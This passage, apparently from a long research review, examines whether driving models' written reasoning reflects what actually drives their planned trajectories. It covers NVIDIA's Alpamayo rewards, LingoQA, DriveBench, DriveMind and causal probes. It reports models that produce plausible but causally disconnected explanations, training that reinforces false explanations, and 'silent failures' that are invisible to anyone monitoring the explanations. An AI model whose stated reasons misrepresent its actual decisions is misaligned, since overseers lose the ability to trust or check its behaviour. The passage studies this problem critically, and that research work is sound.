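- The vectors for the car's recent motion show whether it has already begun to slow. This isn't image information, but an earlier image may have caused the slowing. Researchers refer to the car's own speed, past positions and route instruction as ego inputs.

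NVIDIA's labelling rules give priority to the immediate cause, so a well-trained Alpamayo should give the vehicle in front as its reason for slowing here, even if its trajectory depends only on the light.

NVIDIA presents the traces as real explanations. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), the company launched the first public version of Alpamayo as a model whose traces show the logic behind each decision, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Alpamayo lets cars "explain their driving decisions". NVIDIA also tells developers that the traces take them beyond "black-box" path planning. The architecture allows the traces to explain the model's decisions but doesn't guarantee that they do, because the action expert could get everything it needs from the image and motion vectors.

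### Rewarding agreement between text and trajectory

*Alpamayo-R1* describes three stages of training. In the first, the language model learns to predict trajectory tokens, and the action expert learns to produce trajectories from the cache. NVIDIA's researchers block the action expert's errors from changing the language model. In the second, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the reasoning and trajectories in the Chain of Causation dataset. The researchers found that after this stage the model can copy mistakes in the labels, memorize common phrases, name causes that aren't in the scene, and write one thing while planning another.

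The third stage uses reinforcement learning to correct this. For each scene, the model produces several outputs, each with a reasoning trace and a trajectory, and a program scores them with three rewards.

The reasoning reward comes from a critic, another large model that scores the trace from 0 to 5. It compares the trace's stated behaviour and causes with the reference text and one set of camera images.

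To compute the agreement reward, which NVIDIA calls reasoning-action consistency, a program converts the trajectory into simple labels such as "gentle decelerate", "stop" or "steer left". It then works out the intended behaviour from the reasoning trace and compares the two by fixed rules. The reward is 1 if both the speed and the steering match. It is 0 if either differs, or if the program can't find a recognized decision in the trace.

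The trajectory reward favours paths that stay close to the human driver's, avoid collisions and don't jerk.

The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each output with others for the same scene. If output i has a total reward rᵢ and the group's average is r̄, its advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

and its weight in training is

wᵢ = exp(βAᵢ) / Σ exp(βAⱼ)

where β controls how strongly training favours the best outputs. Training makes outputs with a high weight more likely, and a KL penalty stops the model from drifting too far from where it started.

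The table gives an example for the red-light scene, using made-up scores. The reference text gives the braking car as the cause. For simplicity, β is 1 and the total is the agreement reward plus one-fifth of the critic's score.

| Reasoning trace | Trajectory | Critic | Agreement | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down because the car ahead is braking | slows | 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
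| Slow down because the car ahead is braking | keeps speed | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Slow down because the light is red | slows | 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| Keep speed because the road is clear | keeps speed | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.18 |

The agreement reward checks only whether the car does what the trace describes and ignores the stated cause, so both traces that accompany a slowing car get the same reward. It also gives full marks when the trace describes keeping speed and the car does so through the red light. The critic compares the stated cause with a label written by someone else, not with anything inside the model. If this model's braking depended only on the traffic light, the first output would still get the most weight, and training would reinforce a false explanation.

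The agreement reward in *Alpamayo-R1* tests only whether the text matches the action, not whether the stated cause produced it. The paper's claim that the reward is meant to ensure that the action "faithfully follows" the reasoning is therefore too strong.

NVIDIA's researchers tested the rewards on a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | ADE from human path | Critic's score | Agreement | Close encounters |
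|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, agreement and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the model was trained with the reasoning reward alone, the critic's score rose by 45%, but the text matched the trajectory less often than before, in 53% of cases. The model had learned to write better explanations of what a good driver would do, while its own plan got slightly worse. NVIDIA's researchers describe such explanations as fluent but "causally disconnected".

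Adding the agreement reward raised the match between text and plan to 0.85. A model can raise this score by changing its plan to fit the text or its text to fit the plan, and the score doesn't show which happened. The fall in ADE from 2.19 to 1.92 metres suggests that at least the plans changed. In the final version, text and trajectory still disagreed in 17% of cases.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the critic that graded the finished model also supplied its training reward, and a model can learn to produce what a particular critic scores highly. NVIDIA's researchers write that the trajectory tokens let GRPO train reasoning and action together, but on the road the trajectory comes from the action expert. The agreement the language model has learned between its reasoning and its own trajectory tokens may therefore carry over only partly.

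### How much the reasoning improved the driving

If writing reasons improves the trajectory, the model might be using those reasons to plan it. *Alpamayo-R1* compares three versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. One output only trajectories, another first wrote brief movement labels such as "gentle decelerate", and the third first wrote full reasons. On difficult scenes, each version produced six trajectories, and the researchers measured the ADE of the one closest to the human driver's path. It was 0.994 metres for trajectories alone, 0.928 with movement labels and 0.868 with reasons.

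The improvement with reasons is about 13%, or 12% in NVIDIA's rounding. Labels without reasons produced roughly half of that improvement. On ordinary scenes the gain was smaller, with the error falling from 0.834 to 0.794 metres.

In closed-loop simulation on 75 difficult scenes, the model left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the version without reasoning. NVIDIA also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters with other road users. That rate fell from 4% to 3%, with uncertainties of 3 and 2 percentage points, which is no evidence of an improvement with so few scenes.

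Like the FocusDrive results, these figures compare separately trained models. Learning to write about causes may teach a network to represent the scene better, even if the text doesn't affect the trajectory. A model that writes 40 tokens before it plans also does more computation. To separate these effects, researchers have to change the text within a single trained model.

### From the paper to the released models

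The model in the paper differs from the models that other researchers can download. The paper's experiments use language models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the gains from reinforcement learning come from the smallest. In January 2026, NVIDIA released a larger model called Alpamayo 1, which it describes as an 8.2-billion-parameter language model with a 2.3-billion-parameter action expert. Researchers who later tested the released models often call this one Alpamayo-R1. They say that it had only supervised training and that version 1.5 is the one trained with reinforcement learning.

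The rise in agreement from 0.62 to 0.85 is therefore weak evidence about Alpamayo 1. If a test finds that Alpamayo 1's text and trajectory conflict, the extra training might have reduced that conflict. The two models also differ in intended use. NVIDIA's researchers drove the paper's model in a test car on city streets, and it produced a reason and a plan in 99 milliseconds on a workstation processor. IT-Online reports that the Alpamayo models are not meant to run directly in vehicles, and that developers would instead use them as teacher models to train smaller ones that do.

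Alpamayo 2 Super followed on 4 August 2026, according to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. It still combines a language model with a diffusion-based action expert, and NVIDIA states that its training included reinforcement learning. Besides trajectories and reasons, it outputs high-level decisions such as yielding, answers questions about the scene and points to the objects it mentions. On 1,434 difficult samples, the best of six trajectories had an ADE of 0.911 metres. This can't be compared with the paper's 0.868 metres because the test scenes differ.

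The new model can also write chain-of-causation labels for other companies' driving videos, and developers can train their own models on these labels. On 8,000 of NVIDIA's own clips, its labels had a similarity of 0.652 to experts' labels. In Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, Huang says that NVIDIA's tools will help robotaxis "explain decisions, earn trust". But a smaller model trained this way would learn to give Alpamayo's reasons for a manoeuvre, which may not be the smaller model's own reasons.

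In November 2026, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a version that runs inside the car. It uses a language model with 2 billion parameters and turns camera images into a trajectory in 160 to 190 milliseconds on NVIDIA's in-car computer. NVIDIA trained it with reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation, and reports that this improved closed-loop driving by 48.9% over the best version without reinforcement learning.

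A model called AlpaJudge scored the reasoning during development, and developers can use its scores as a training reward. One version compares the reasoning with a reference text, and another needs no reference. NVIDIA calibrated AlpaJudge against human judgement, which should make it a better measure of plausibility than a general-purpose critic. But like human judges, it can't assess faithfulness.

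Alpamayo 2 Edge writes a reason only when it needs one, an approach NVIDIA's researchers had proposed as future work in *Alpamayo-R1*. During routine driving, it saves time by generating the trajectory without writing any text first. This shows that its controller can plan from images, motion and route alone.

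## Checking the text against the scene and the manoeuvre

The easiest way to test a driving explanation is to compare the model's text with a reference answer, the objects in the scene or the planned trajectory, without changing the model. These tests can cover thousands of outputs with little effort. Researchers sometimes also treat the results as evidence of what caused the action, but the tests can't show that.

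### From word overlap to a trained judge

Word-overlap measures can give a wrong answer a high score, so Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LingoQA*, looked for a better way to score answers. In one of their examples, a model's answer "The traffic lights are showing red" gets a CIDEr score of 329, although the lights are green in the reference answer.

Marcu and colleagues at Wayve first tried GPT-4 as a judge. They gave it the question, two reference answers and the model's answer, and asked for a grade from 0 to 5. This worked much better than word overlap, although in one case GPT-4 marked a wrong traffic light colour as correct. It was also slow, taking 13 to 50 minutes to grade answers to 500 questions.

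They then trained a small language model, Lingo-Judge, for this one job. Human annotators marked answers from early driving models as correct or incorrect, and Lingo-Judge learned to predict their verdicts from the question, a reference answer and the model's answer. The researchers corrected its mistakes on further answers and added the corrections to the training data. Each question has two reference answers, and the final score is the higher of the two estimates:

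S = max(F(answer, reference 1), F(answer, reference 2))

where F is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. If an answer gets 0.2 against one reference and 0.9 against the other, S is 0.9, so a model isn't penalized for choosing one of two acceptable answers.

The table shows how well each measure correlated with human ratings. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only the rankings.

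| Measure | Pearson | Spearman | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingo-Judge | 0.993 | 0.950 | 10.5 s |
| GPT-4 | 0.988 | 0.941 | 812 s |
| METEOR | 0.891 | 0.876 | 8.0 s |
| CIDEr | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.2 s |
| BLEU | 0.881 | 0.835 | 0.1 s |

These correlations compare average scores for 15 models and two groups of people, so they show how well a measure ranks whole systems. For instance, people gave one model an average score of 0.509 and another 0.361. CIDEr reversed that order, with scores of 50 and 56, while Lingo-Judge preserved it, with 52.6% and 35.8%.

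Single answers are harder to judge. Lingo-Judge agreed with human verdicts on 95% of a held-out set, but on only 65% of the answers from FUYU, a general-purpose model that writes longer answers. It rated 45.4% of FUYU's answers correct, while people gave them an average of 17.7%. Marcu and colleagues warn that it works best on short answers in the style of its training data and probably won't carry over to new questions. It remains the standard measure on its own benchmark, LingoQA, and *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) uses it as the main measure there.

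Lingo-Judge receives no video, so it can check an answer only against what the annotators wrote. When asked whether any vehicle had stopped at the zebra crossing, one model answered that none had. The reference answer was "There is no zebra crossing". Lingo-Judge gave the model's answer a 93% chance of being correct, but human annotators disagreed.

Some LingoQA questions ask for the car's current action and its justification. The model under test answers from video and doesn't drive the car, so even a perfect judge would measure the plausibility of its answers, not their faithfulness.

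The researchers also trained a language model on LingoQA's questions and answers without any images, and Lingo-Judge rated 38.8% of its answers correct. Their own model, which received five video frames, scored 60.8%. The model without images therefore reached nearly two thirds of that score.

### DriveBench and answers without images

Researchers have long removed the image from a question to check whether a model is guessing. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that a 2017 study showed that models trained on a popular set of questions about photographs could answer correctly from the question text alone. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to driving with a benchmark called DriveBench.

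They took 200 moments from DriveLM, with 1,261 questions about how other road users are moving, what they will do next, what the car should do and what it is about to do. Twelve vision-language models answered these questions under three conditions:

- with the original images;
- with images damaged in one of 15 ways, such as fog, motion blur or a dead camera;
- with completely black images, which left only the text of the question.

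GPT-3.5-turbo graded the answers from 0 to 100, using written criteria for correctness and explanation quality. GPT-4o, the strongest model overall, got almost the same grades in all three conditions.

| Questions about | Original images | Damaged images | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current scene (perception) | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| Other road users' next moves (prediction) | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
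| What the car should do (planning) | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| What the car is about to do (behaviour) | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |

On multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour, the human participants' grade fell from 69.5 to 54.1 when the images were damaged. The damaged images therefore probably lacked some of the information GPT-4o needed, and the black images showed nothing at all, yet its grades stayed stable.

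An eloquent explanation can raise a grade even if the answer is wrong, so Xie and colleagues also counted correct answers to the multiple-choice questions. On questions about the current scene, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with images and 59.5% without. Of the other six models in this comparison, three lost no more than 2.5 percentage points without images, while three, including the larger version of Qwen2-VL, lost between 20 and 37. The models therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on the image.

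The question text helps a model guess the answer. A typical question is whether the object at certain pixel coordinates is going ahead, turning left or turning right. In an example from the paper, a model given no image infers from coordinates near the centre that the object is probably a vehicle on the road and most likely going ahead. In the original DriveLM data, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own behaviour are "going ahead".

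Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but perhaps not completely. They report that LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" however the images were damaged, and that its larger version got exactly 50% of the questions about the current scene right, with or without images. This suggests that about half the correct answers were still "going ahead". If so, always giving that answer would score about 50%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options, and GPT-4o's 59% with images is a modest result.

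The questions about the car's own behaviour are less informative. They have four options, and GPT-4o got 25.5% right with images and 24.0% without. It was guessing in both conditions, so removing the images could not meaningfully lower its accuracy.

Equal scores with and without a visible image also don't prove that a model ignores the image. It might answer from the image when there is one and from general knowledge when there isn't, and get different questions right each time. A stricter test would count how many individual answers change when the image is blacked out.

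The instructions may also have encouraged guessing, because they told the models to explain their answers and didn't offer "I don't know" as a choice. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, some models replied that they couldn't determine the answer. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test that lets models abstain. Without images, Gemma-4-12B abstained on 2,884 of 2,991 questions that the images would have settled. Some of the confident answers in DriveBench may therefore result from how the researchers asked the questions.

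Later work suggests that the problem goes beyond DriveBench and its models. *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at the robotaxi company Zoox on machine-written multiple-choice questions. Without images, the model still scored 66.9% above random guessing, because the wording gave away the answers. Rewriting the questions and changing the training reduced the margin to 2.9%.

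Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six open models on yes-or-no driving questions in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* They also report confident decisions without visual input. When given images, PaliGemma and SmolVLM both got 66.7% of the bad-weather questions right. PaliGemma did about equally well whether the correct answer was yes or no, but SmolVLM got 85.8% right when it was no and 43.8% when it was yes, because it tended to answer no whatever the scene.

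None of these models was driving, so the results concern only whether the text depends on the scene. An explanation such as "The car should slow down and keep a safe distance" fits most busy streets, and a grader will usually accept it. An explanation should count as evidence that a model recognized a hazard only if it changes when the hazard disappears from the image.

### "Fidelity" in 300 outputs of Alpamayo

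Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, tested a model that does produce a trajectory. They ran NVIDIA's released 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo model three times on each of 100 driving clips, with a different random seed each time. They report that overall fidelity was 42.5%, mean consistency between reasoning and action was 48.3%, and 97.7% of trajectories were fragile under mild changes to the image. A program computed all three figures, and no human judge read the traces.

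The 42.5% is the average of two scores that measure different things, over the 282 outputs for which the dataset had labels of nearby objects. The first, entity fidelity, averaged 35.3%. A keyword search finds the things that the trace mentions, and the program compares them with the labels:

entity fidelity = |M ∩ P| / |M ∪ R|

M is the set of things mentioned, P is the set of things present, and R is the set of things present that are close enough to count as relevant. The vertical bars mean the number of things in a set. A pedestrian counts as relevant within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side.

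This formula penalizes short explanations. Suppose the car slows "because the vehicle ahead is braking", while another car drives in the next lane and a pedestrian walks along the pavement. The trace mentions one of three relevant things, so it scores 1/3, although it is true and may name the only cause. NVIDIA trained the model to name only the causes of its decision, so many good traces will probably score low. The labels also cover only automobiles, people, trailers and trams, so they can't be used to check whether a red light mentioned in a trace was there.

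Statements about things that weren't there were much rarer (25 instances, or 8.9%), and mentions of a vehicle ahead were correct 98.1% of the time. Most of the shortfall in entity fidelity therefore probably comes from what the traces left out.

The same applies to the 94 "missed pedestrians". These are the outputs, a third of the 282, whose trace didn't mention a pedestrian when one was within range. Each clip was run three times, so one pedestrian can count three times. Some of the pedestrians may have been irrelevant to the car's path, and the trajectory may have allowed for the others even though the trace didn't mention them. The figure is a reason not to use the traces as a list of hazards, but it doesn't show that the model failed to detect anyone.

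The second score, action fidelity, measures whether the trajectory matches the text. It averaged 49.6%. If the text includes "stop", for instance, the planned speed must be below 0.5 metres per second at the end of the trajectory, and 37.9% of the stated stops failed this test. Some of these may be real contradictions, but others may have failed because Alpamayo plans only 6.4 seconds ahead. A car that slows from 10 metres per second by 1 metre per second every second is still moving at 3.6 metres per second when the plan ends, so it would fail even though it is braking to a stop.

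The consistency figure of 48.3% comes from a separate comparison of text and trajectory over all 300 outputs, and it is hard to reconcile with the results for individual actions. Statements about keeping the lane or moving over slightly matched the trajectory every time, "decelerate" matched 69.0% of the time and "stop" 62.1%, so the average must include something that scored much lower. Mayumu and colleagues also classify 160 outputs (53.3%) as having low consistency but count only 78 mismatches. Perhaps traces without a recognized action scored zero, but they don't explain this. The finding that the text matches the trajectory less well on speed than on steering is more reliable than the average.

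For the last test, the researchers blurred the front camera's images and covered 10% of them with a rectangle. The trajectory changed in 259 of 265 usable runs (97.7%). But Alpamayo draws its trajectories partly at random, and the paper doesn't report how far a path had to move to count as changed, or how often it would have moved with the images left alone. The researchers drew two trajectories from each set of altered images, and the average spread between them was 0.978 metres. If a small movement counted as a change, chance alone could account for many of the 259 changes.

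They call a run faithful if both the text and the trajectory changed, which happened in 83.4% of the runs, and a silent failure if only the trajectory changed, which happened in 14.3%. The first label is too generous because a new random seed alone changed the text in 88 of the 100 clips, so both outputs will often change for unrelated reasons. The test also doesn't check whether the new text explains the new path. The silent failures are more worrying because anyone monitoring the car through its explanations would have noticed nothing, though the size of the change matters here too.

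"Fidelity" in this paper combines accuracy, completeness and agreement with the action. Mayumu and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, but neither half of the score tests whether the stated cause influenced the trajectory. A model could score 100% with text that had no effect on its driving, or score poorly with a short trace that named the true cause.

Their strongest evidence that fidelity matters for safety is that outputs scoring below 50% had an average trajectory error of 2.28 metres, compared with 1.69 metres for the rest. Crowded junctions could produce this difference without any link between text and path. They have more objects for a trace to leave out, which lowers fidelity, and are harder to drive through, which raises the error.

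### Why agreement can't settle causation

A similar problem affects every comparison of text with action. If a car's past positions show that it is already slowing, a model can continue the slowdown in its trajectory and also write "slow down because the light is red". The text and the trajectory agree because both follow from the car's recent motion. The image can also be a shared cause, as in ADAPT, where the text and the controls come from the same image features.

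The table compares two imaginary controllers. One follows the written text, and the other ignores it and continues the car's recent motion.

| Recent motion | Text before the trajectory | Follows the text | Ignores the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| slowing | "slow down", written by the model | slows | slows |
| steady | "keep speed", written by the model | keeps speed | keeps speed |
| slowing | "keep speed", inserted by a tester | keeps speed | slows |
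| steady | "slow down", inserted by a tester | slows | keeps speed |

A test that only observes outputs covers just the first two rows, where text and action agree perfectly for both controllers. More scenes of the same kind wouldn't cover the last two rows, because the model never writes that text by itself and someone has to insert it.

Mayumu and colleagues' formal definition of faithfulness has the same problem. It requires that the text add almost no information about the trajectory beyond what the scene already provides. The controller that ignores the text meets this condition. A model that chose at random between two safe plans, wrote down its choice and then followed it would fail, even though its text would determine the action, because the text would reveal which plan was coming.

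A better test would compare the three runs of each clip. The data could have supported this comparison, but the paper doesn't report it. The images stayed the same across the runs, while the text often changed by chance. If the car tended to slow in the runs where the model wrote "slow down" and to keep its speed in the others, a shared cause in the images or the recent motion couldn't explain the difference.

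True statements can also go unused. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, trained a vision-language model to write down facts about a scene, such as the state of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. The stated distance was within 2 metres of the true value in about three quarters of scenes. They then gave the facts to two trained components that choose between a planner's candidate paths, and found no detectable benefit in either. They therefore ask separately whether a fact is right, whether it changes the path and whether the change improves the driving.

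A mismatch between the text and the trajectory is more informative than a match. If the model writes "stop" and the trajectory clearly continues without slowing, the text is wrong about the plan, however the model produced it. But the text may still have influenced the plan, since the model might have planned a higher speed without it. *VLADriveBench* (2026) both compares text with action and intervenes on the text, and it reports that the two methods lead to different conclusions.

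## Which inputs the planned trajectory depends on

A planned trajectory can depend on the camera images, the reasoning trace and the ego inputs, such as the car's speed and past positions. To test which inputs matter, researchers either train a new model without one of them and compare the driving, or change one input to a trained model and measure the effect. In several models, the ego inputs matter far more than the images or the reasoning trace.

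### Planning from speed alone

This problem predates driving models that produce text. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained Ego-MLP, a small network that uses no cameras and receives only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and route command. On nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, its three-second plans were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's path. VAD, a planner that uses cameras, averaged 0.37 metres with information about the car's own motion and 1.25 metres without it. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed gave 0.83 metres. Plans made without cameras score this well partly because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight.

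The researchers then changed the inputs of the trained VAD model. Blank images disabled its object detection completely but raised the planning error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading raised the error to 3.19 metres, and setting the reading to zero raised the error to 6.16 metres. The planning error grew almost in proportion to the error in the speed, which suggests that VAD scales its path to the speed reading.

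Average distance understates what the images contribute, though. With blank images, the share of VAD's paths that crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.47% to 3.71%, and the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. The cameras mattered in a small number of scenes, which have little weight in an average dominated by straight roads.

### How the DriveMind samples were made

VAD writes no text, but in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) studied models that write their reasoning before the trajectory. The researchers built a dataset, DriveMind, in which they could remove each kind of input separately. Its roughly 50,000 samples come from nuPlan, a collection of real drives with detailed records of lanes, traffic lights and other road users.

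The samples cover 61 kinds of scene. The researchers drew from each kind in proportion to the square root of its frequency, so that common kinds would not dominate. A kind that occurs 100 times as often as another supplies only 10 times as many samples.

Each sample contains images taken by eight cameras at the same moment. The accompanying text gives the car's current speed, its positions and speeds over the past three seconds, and the coordinates of a point on the next stretch of road. The model must write its reasoning and then list the car's position and speed every 0.2 seconds for the next three seconds.

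GPT-4.1 wrote most of the reasoning for the training samples. It received the images and the recorded facts about the scene, and for the driving decision it also received the path that the human driver later took. It was instructed to explain that path in predictive language without revealing that it had been given the path. The stated decision should therefore fit the recorded path very well, but it is a rationalization of a known outcome.

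People reviewed about 5,000 samples and found only two that needed rewriting, which is good evidence that the reasons are plausible. In the sample that Song and colleagues print, the decision refers to the car's speed and its recent changes of velocity, so the reasoning text contains some of the same information as the ego inputs.

### Training without reasoning, images or ego inputs

Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on several versions of the data. They tested the trained models on 14 types of nuPlan scene, with 200 scenes per type.

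The open-loop score compares the model's plans with the human driver's path:

open-loop score = 100 × M × (2A + 2F + H + K) / 6

Each letter is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For three-second plans, M passes if no more than 30% of the plans in a scene stray more than 6 metres from the human path at any point. A and F pass if the average ADE and FDE, respectively, are no more than 8 metres. H and K pass if the average and final heading errors, respectively, are no more than 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees.

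For the closed-loop score, the car follows its own plans in a simulation where the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is zero if the car causes a serious collision, leaves the drivable area or makes hardly any progress. Otherwise it is a weighted average of marks for driving in the right direction, keeping a safe time gap, obeying the speed limit, making progress and driving smoothly.

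| What the model had in training and testing | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images and all ego inputs | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
| Images and all ego inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| Ego inputs only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| Reasoning and images, no past path | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m |
| Reasoning and images, no past path or current speed | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m |
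| Reasoning and images, no ego inputs | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

The model with neither images nor reasoning did as well as the full model. Song and colleagues found the same with LLaVA-1.6, another vision-language model. The version with only ego inputs scored 93.03 and 92.87, while the full version scored 92.22 and 91.32. They propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, that current training teaches a model to plan from the ego inputs and to write its reasoning as a by-product.

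The low scores at the bottom of the table are only weak support for this, because images from a single moment can't show how fast the car is moving. A model without ego inputs lacks that information and couldn't recover it by using its cameras better. The individual steps fit this explanation. Removing the past path lowered the open-loop score by about 10 points, removing the current speed as well lowered it by another 25, and also removing the route point lowered it by only 3 more.

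The same applies to a comparison by difficulty. Without ego inputs, the open-loop score fell by 47 points in hard scenes, such as turns, and by 19 in simple ones. Song and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on shortcuts when driving is difficult. But where a turning car will be in three seconds depends on its speed, however well the model interprets the scene. In stationary traffic, an image of the queue is often enough to show that the car should stay where it is, and the model scored 94.47 there without ego inputs.

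### What a three-second score can miss

The success of the model without images is harder to explain, but the scoring helps explain it. Suppose a car is 40 metres from a red light and travelling at 10 metres per second. Braking to a stop at 2 metres per second squared takes 25 metres, so the driver can wait 1.5 seconds before braking. After three seconds, a plan that ignores the light and keeps the same speed will be only 2.25 metres ahead of the driver's position, and it passes every part of the open-loop test.

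The recent speeds show when the driver has already started braking, as the dashboard indicator does in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Here, though, the researchers deliberately supply this information.

The closed-loop score is a better check because the car's earlier plans determine where it is when it plans again. But none of the score's components penalizes running a red light unless the car also hits something or nearly does. In some test scenes, a model can also score well by keeping the car still. On "waiting for pedestrian to cross", the model without images or reasoning scored 95.06, against 95.27 for the full model. The ego inputs show that the car is standing still, and staying still for a few more seconds is usually right.

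### Swapping the images and the stated decision

Song and colleagues also altered the inputs of the full model after training, because one model learning to drive without images doesn't prove that another model ignores the images it receives.

When they replaced the images with a contradictory scene, the model scored 92.36 open-loop and 92.27 closed-loop, almost the same as before. In another test, they let the model write its reasoning but replaced the driving decision in it with an incompatible one from a different scene. The model then continued from the altered text to its trajectory and scored 92.39 open-loop and 92.17 closed-loop.

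This is the most direct evidence in the study that the text has little influence. If the car had followed the wrong decisions, it should have collided or fallen behind often enough to lower the closed-loop score. However, the scores don't show how far the trajectories moved. At 5 metres per second, a plan to brake at 1 metre per second squared ends 4.5 metres short of a plan to keep going, yet both can get the maximum open-loop score. The swap also changed only the decision, so the model could still have used its written list of vehicles and lights.

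A more sensitive test would measure how far the edit moves the trajectory and compare that with how far a harmless paraphrase moves it.

### Attention shares

Song and colleagues also measured how the model divides its attention while it writes the trajectory. For one part of the input, such as the reasoning, the share is

share = Σ aⱼ over the tokens in that part / Σ aⱼ over all preceding parts

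where aⱼ is the attention that token j receives from all the trajectory tokens, averaged over the heads in one layer. In the final layer, the images received 1.82%, the ego inputs 26.97% and the reasoning 19.37%. The remaining 52% went to other text, such as the instructions.

Song and colleagues take this as further evidence that the ego inputs dominate, but the ranking depends on the layer. The reasoning ranked above the ego inputs in both the shallow layer and the middle layer they examined, with 21.12% against 17.93% in the middle layer.

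The reasoning received almost a fifth of the attention, yet replacing the decision in it made practically no difference to the scores. Someone who had only the attention shares could easily have concluded that the model was planning from its own reasoning. The same gap between attention weight and effect came up in the hedge example and in the dispute over text classifiers.

The two results come from different versions of the model, which weakens the comparison. The attention shares come from a version after further reinforcement learning, and the replacement test used the version before it. Both versions scored about the same and had the same inputs, so they probably plan in similar ways, but nobody has shown that the later version also ignores a swapped decision.

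A part's share of attention also depends on its length. If every token received equal attention, a part with a quarter of the tokens would have a 25% share. In the printed sample, the reasoning runs to several hundred words and the ego inputs fill a few lines, so the ego inputs probably received many times more attention per token than the reasoning.

The low share for images doesn't prove that they go unused, either. The images received 11.52% of the final layer's attention while the model was writing its reasoning, so information from them could have reached the trajectory through the reasoning tokens. The image swap is better evidence of whether the trajectory depends on the images.

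### False speeds and mirrored paths

Song and colleagues needed about three days to retrain each version of a 7-billion-parameter model. They therefore devised two quicker tests, which they call causal probes, for use on any finished model.

One probe adds a false sideways velocity to the model's input, equal to a fraction δ of the car's speed v, and measures how far the end of the planned path moves. The researchers divide this distance by δ × v × T, where T is the three-second length of the plan. A result of 1 means the path moves exactly as far as the false velocity would carry the car. At 10 metres per second and a δ of 0.1, that distance is 3 metres.

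They tested the version with reinforcement learning on 300 scenes. At a δ of 0.02, the endpoint moved 0.55 metres on average and the ratio was 1.00. At 0.1 it moved 5.89 metres, with a ratio of 2.17, and at 0.3 it moved 15.46 metres. GPT-4o had no special training for driving, but its endpoint also moved, by 2.55 metres at a δ of 0.1, with a ratio of 1.35.

Song and colleagues argue that a model that planned from the scene would correct such a small error, because the images show the car's true position and heading. But the images don't show its velocity. Any planner that relies on its speedometer reading would produce a ratio of 1, and a good planner should normally rely on it, so sensitivity to speed doesn't establish a shortcut.

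Ratios above 2 are more worrying because the model exaggerates the false reading. Cars rarely slide sideways, so a noticeable sideways velocity in the recorded drives would mostly occur in turns, and the model may plan a turn when it receives one. If so, it has learned to associate sideways velocity with turning and doesn't check whether the road bends. The exaggeration could also just be a poor response to an input unlike anything in training.

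The other probe mirrors the car's past path without changing its current speed, so that a drift from the left becomes a drift from the right. The planned manoeuvre consistently changed direction, both in this model and in OmniDrive, an existing system whose training includes counterfactual questions. In every sample that the researchers inspected from their own model, the reasoning still correctly supported one direction while the trajectory went the other way.

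This is stronger evidence than the speed probe because the trajectory followed the falsified history even though the images, the route point and the model's own words all supported the original manoeuvre. A car's past path is legitimate evidence of where it is heading, but it shouldn't outweigh a visible bend in the road.

Song and colleagues also show a car waiting at a red light with pedestrians nearby. After they falsified the car's velocity, the model planned to swerve sideways, although its stated reasoning was to remain stopped. A false velocity calculated as a fraction of the car's speed should be zero for a stationary car, so the car may have been creeping forward, or this case may have used a fixed offset.

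In a further experiment, they rewarded the model during training for mentioning the lights, signs and road users that mattered. It learned to mention more than 70% of them, but a sideways velocity of 10% still moved the endpoint of its trajectory by 5.77 metres. More accurate descriptions were not enough to change how the model planned. Unlike the reward in *Alpamayo-R1*, this one didn't require the trajectory to agree with the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a requirement would have helped.

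### How much other models use their images

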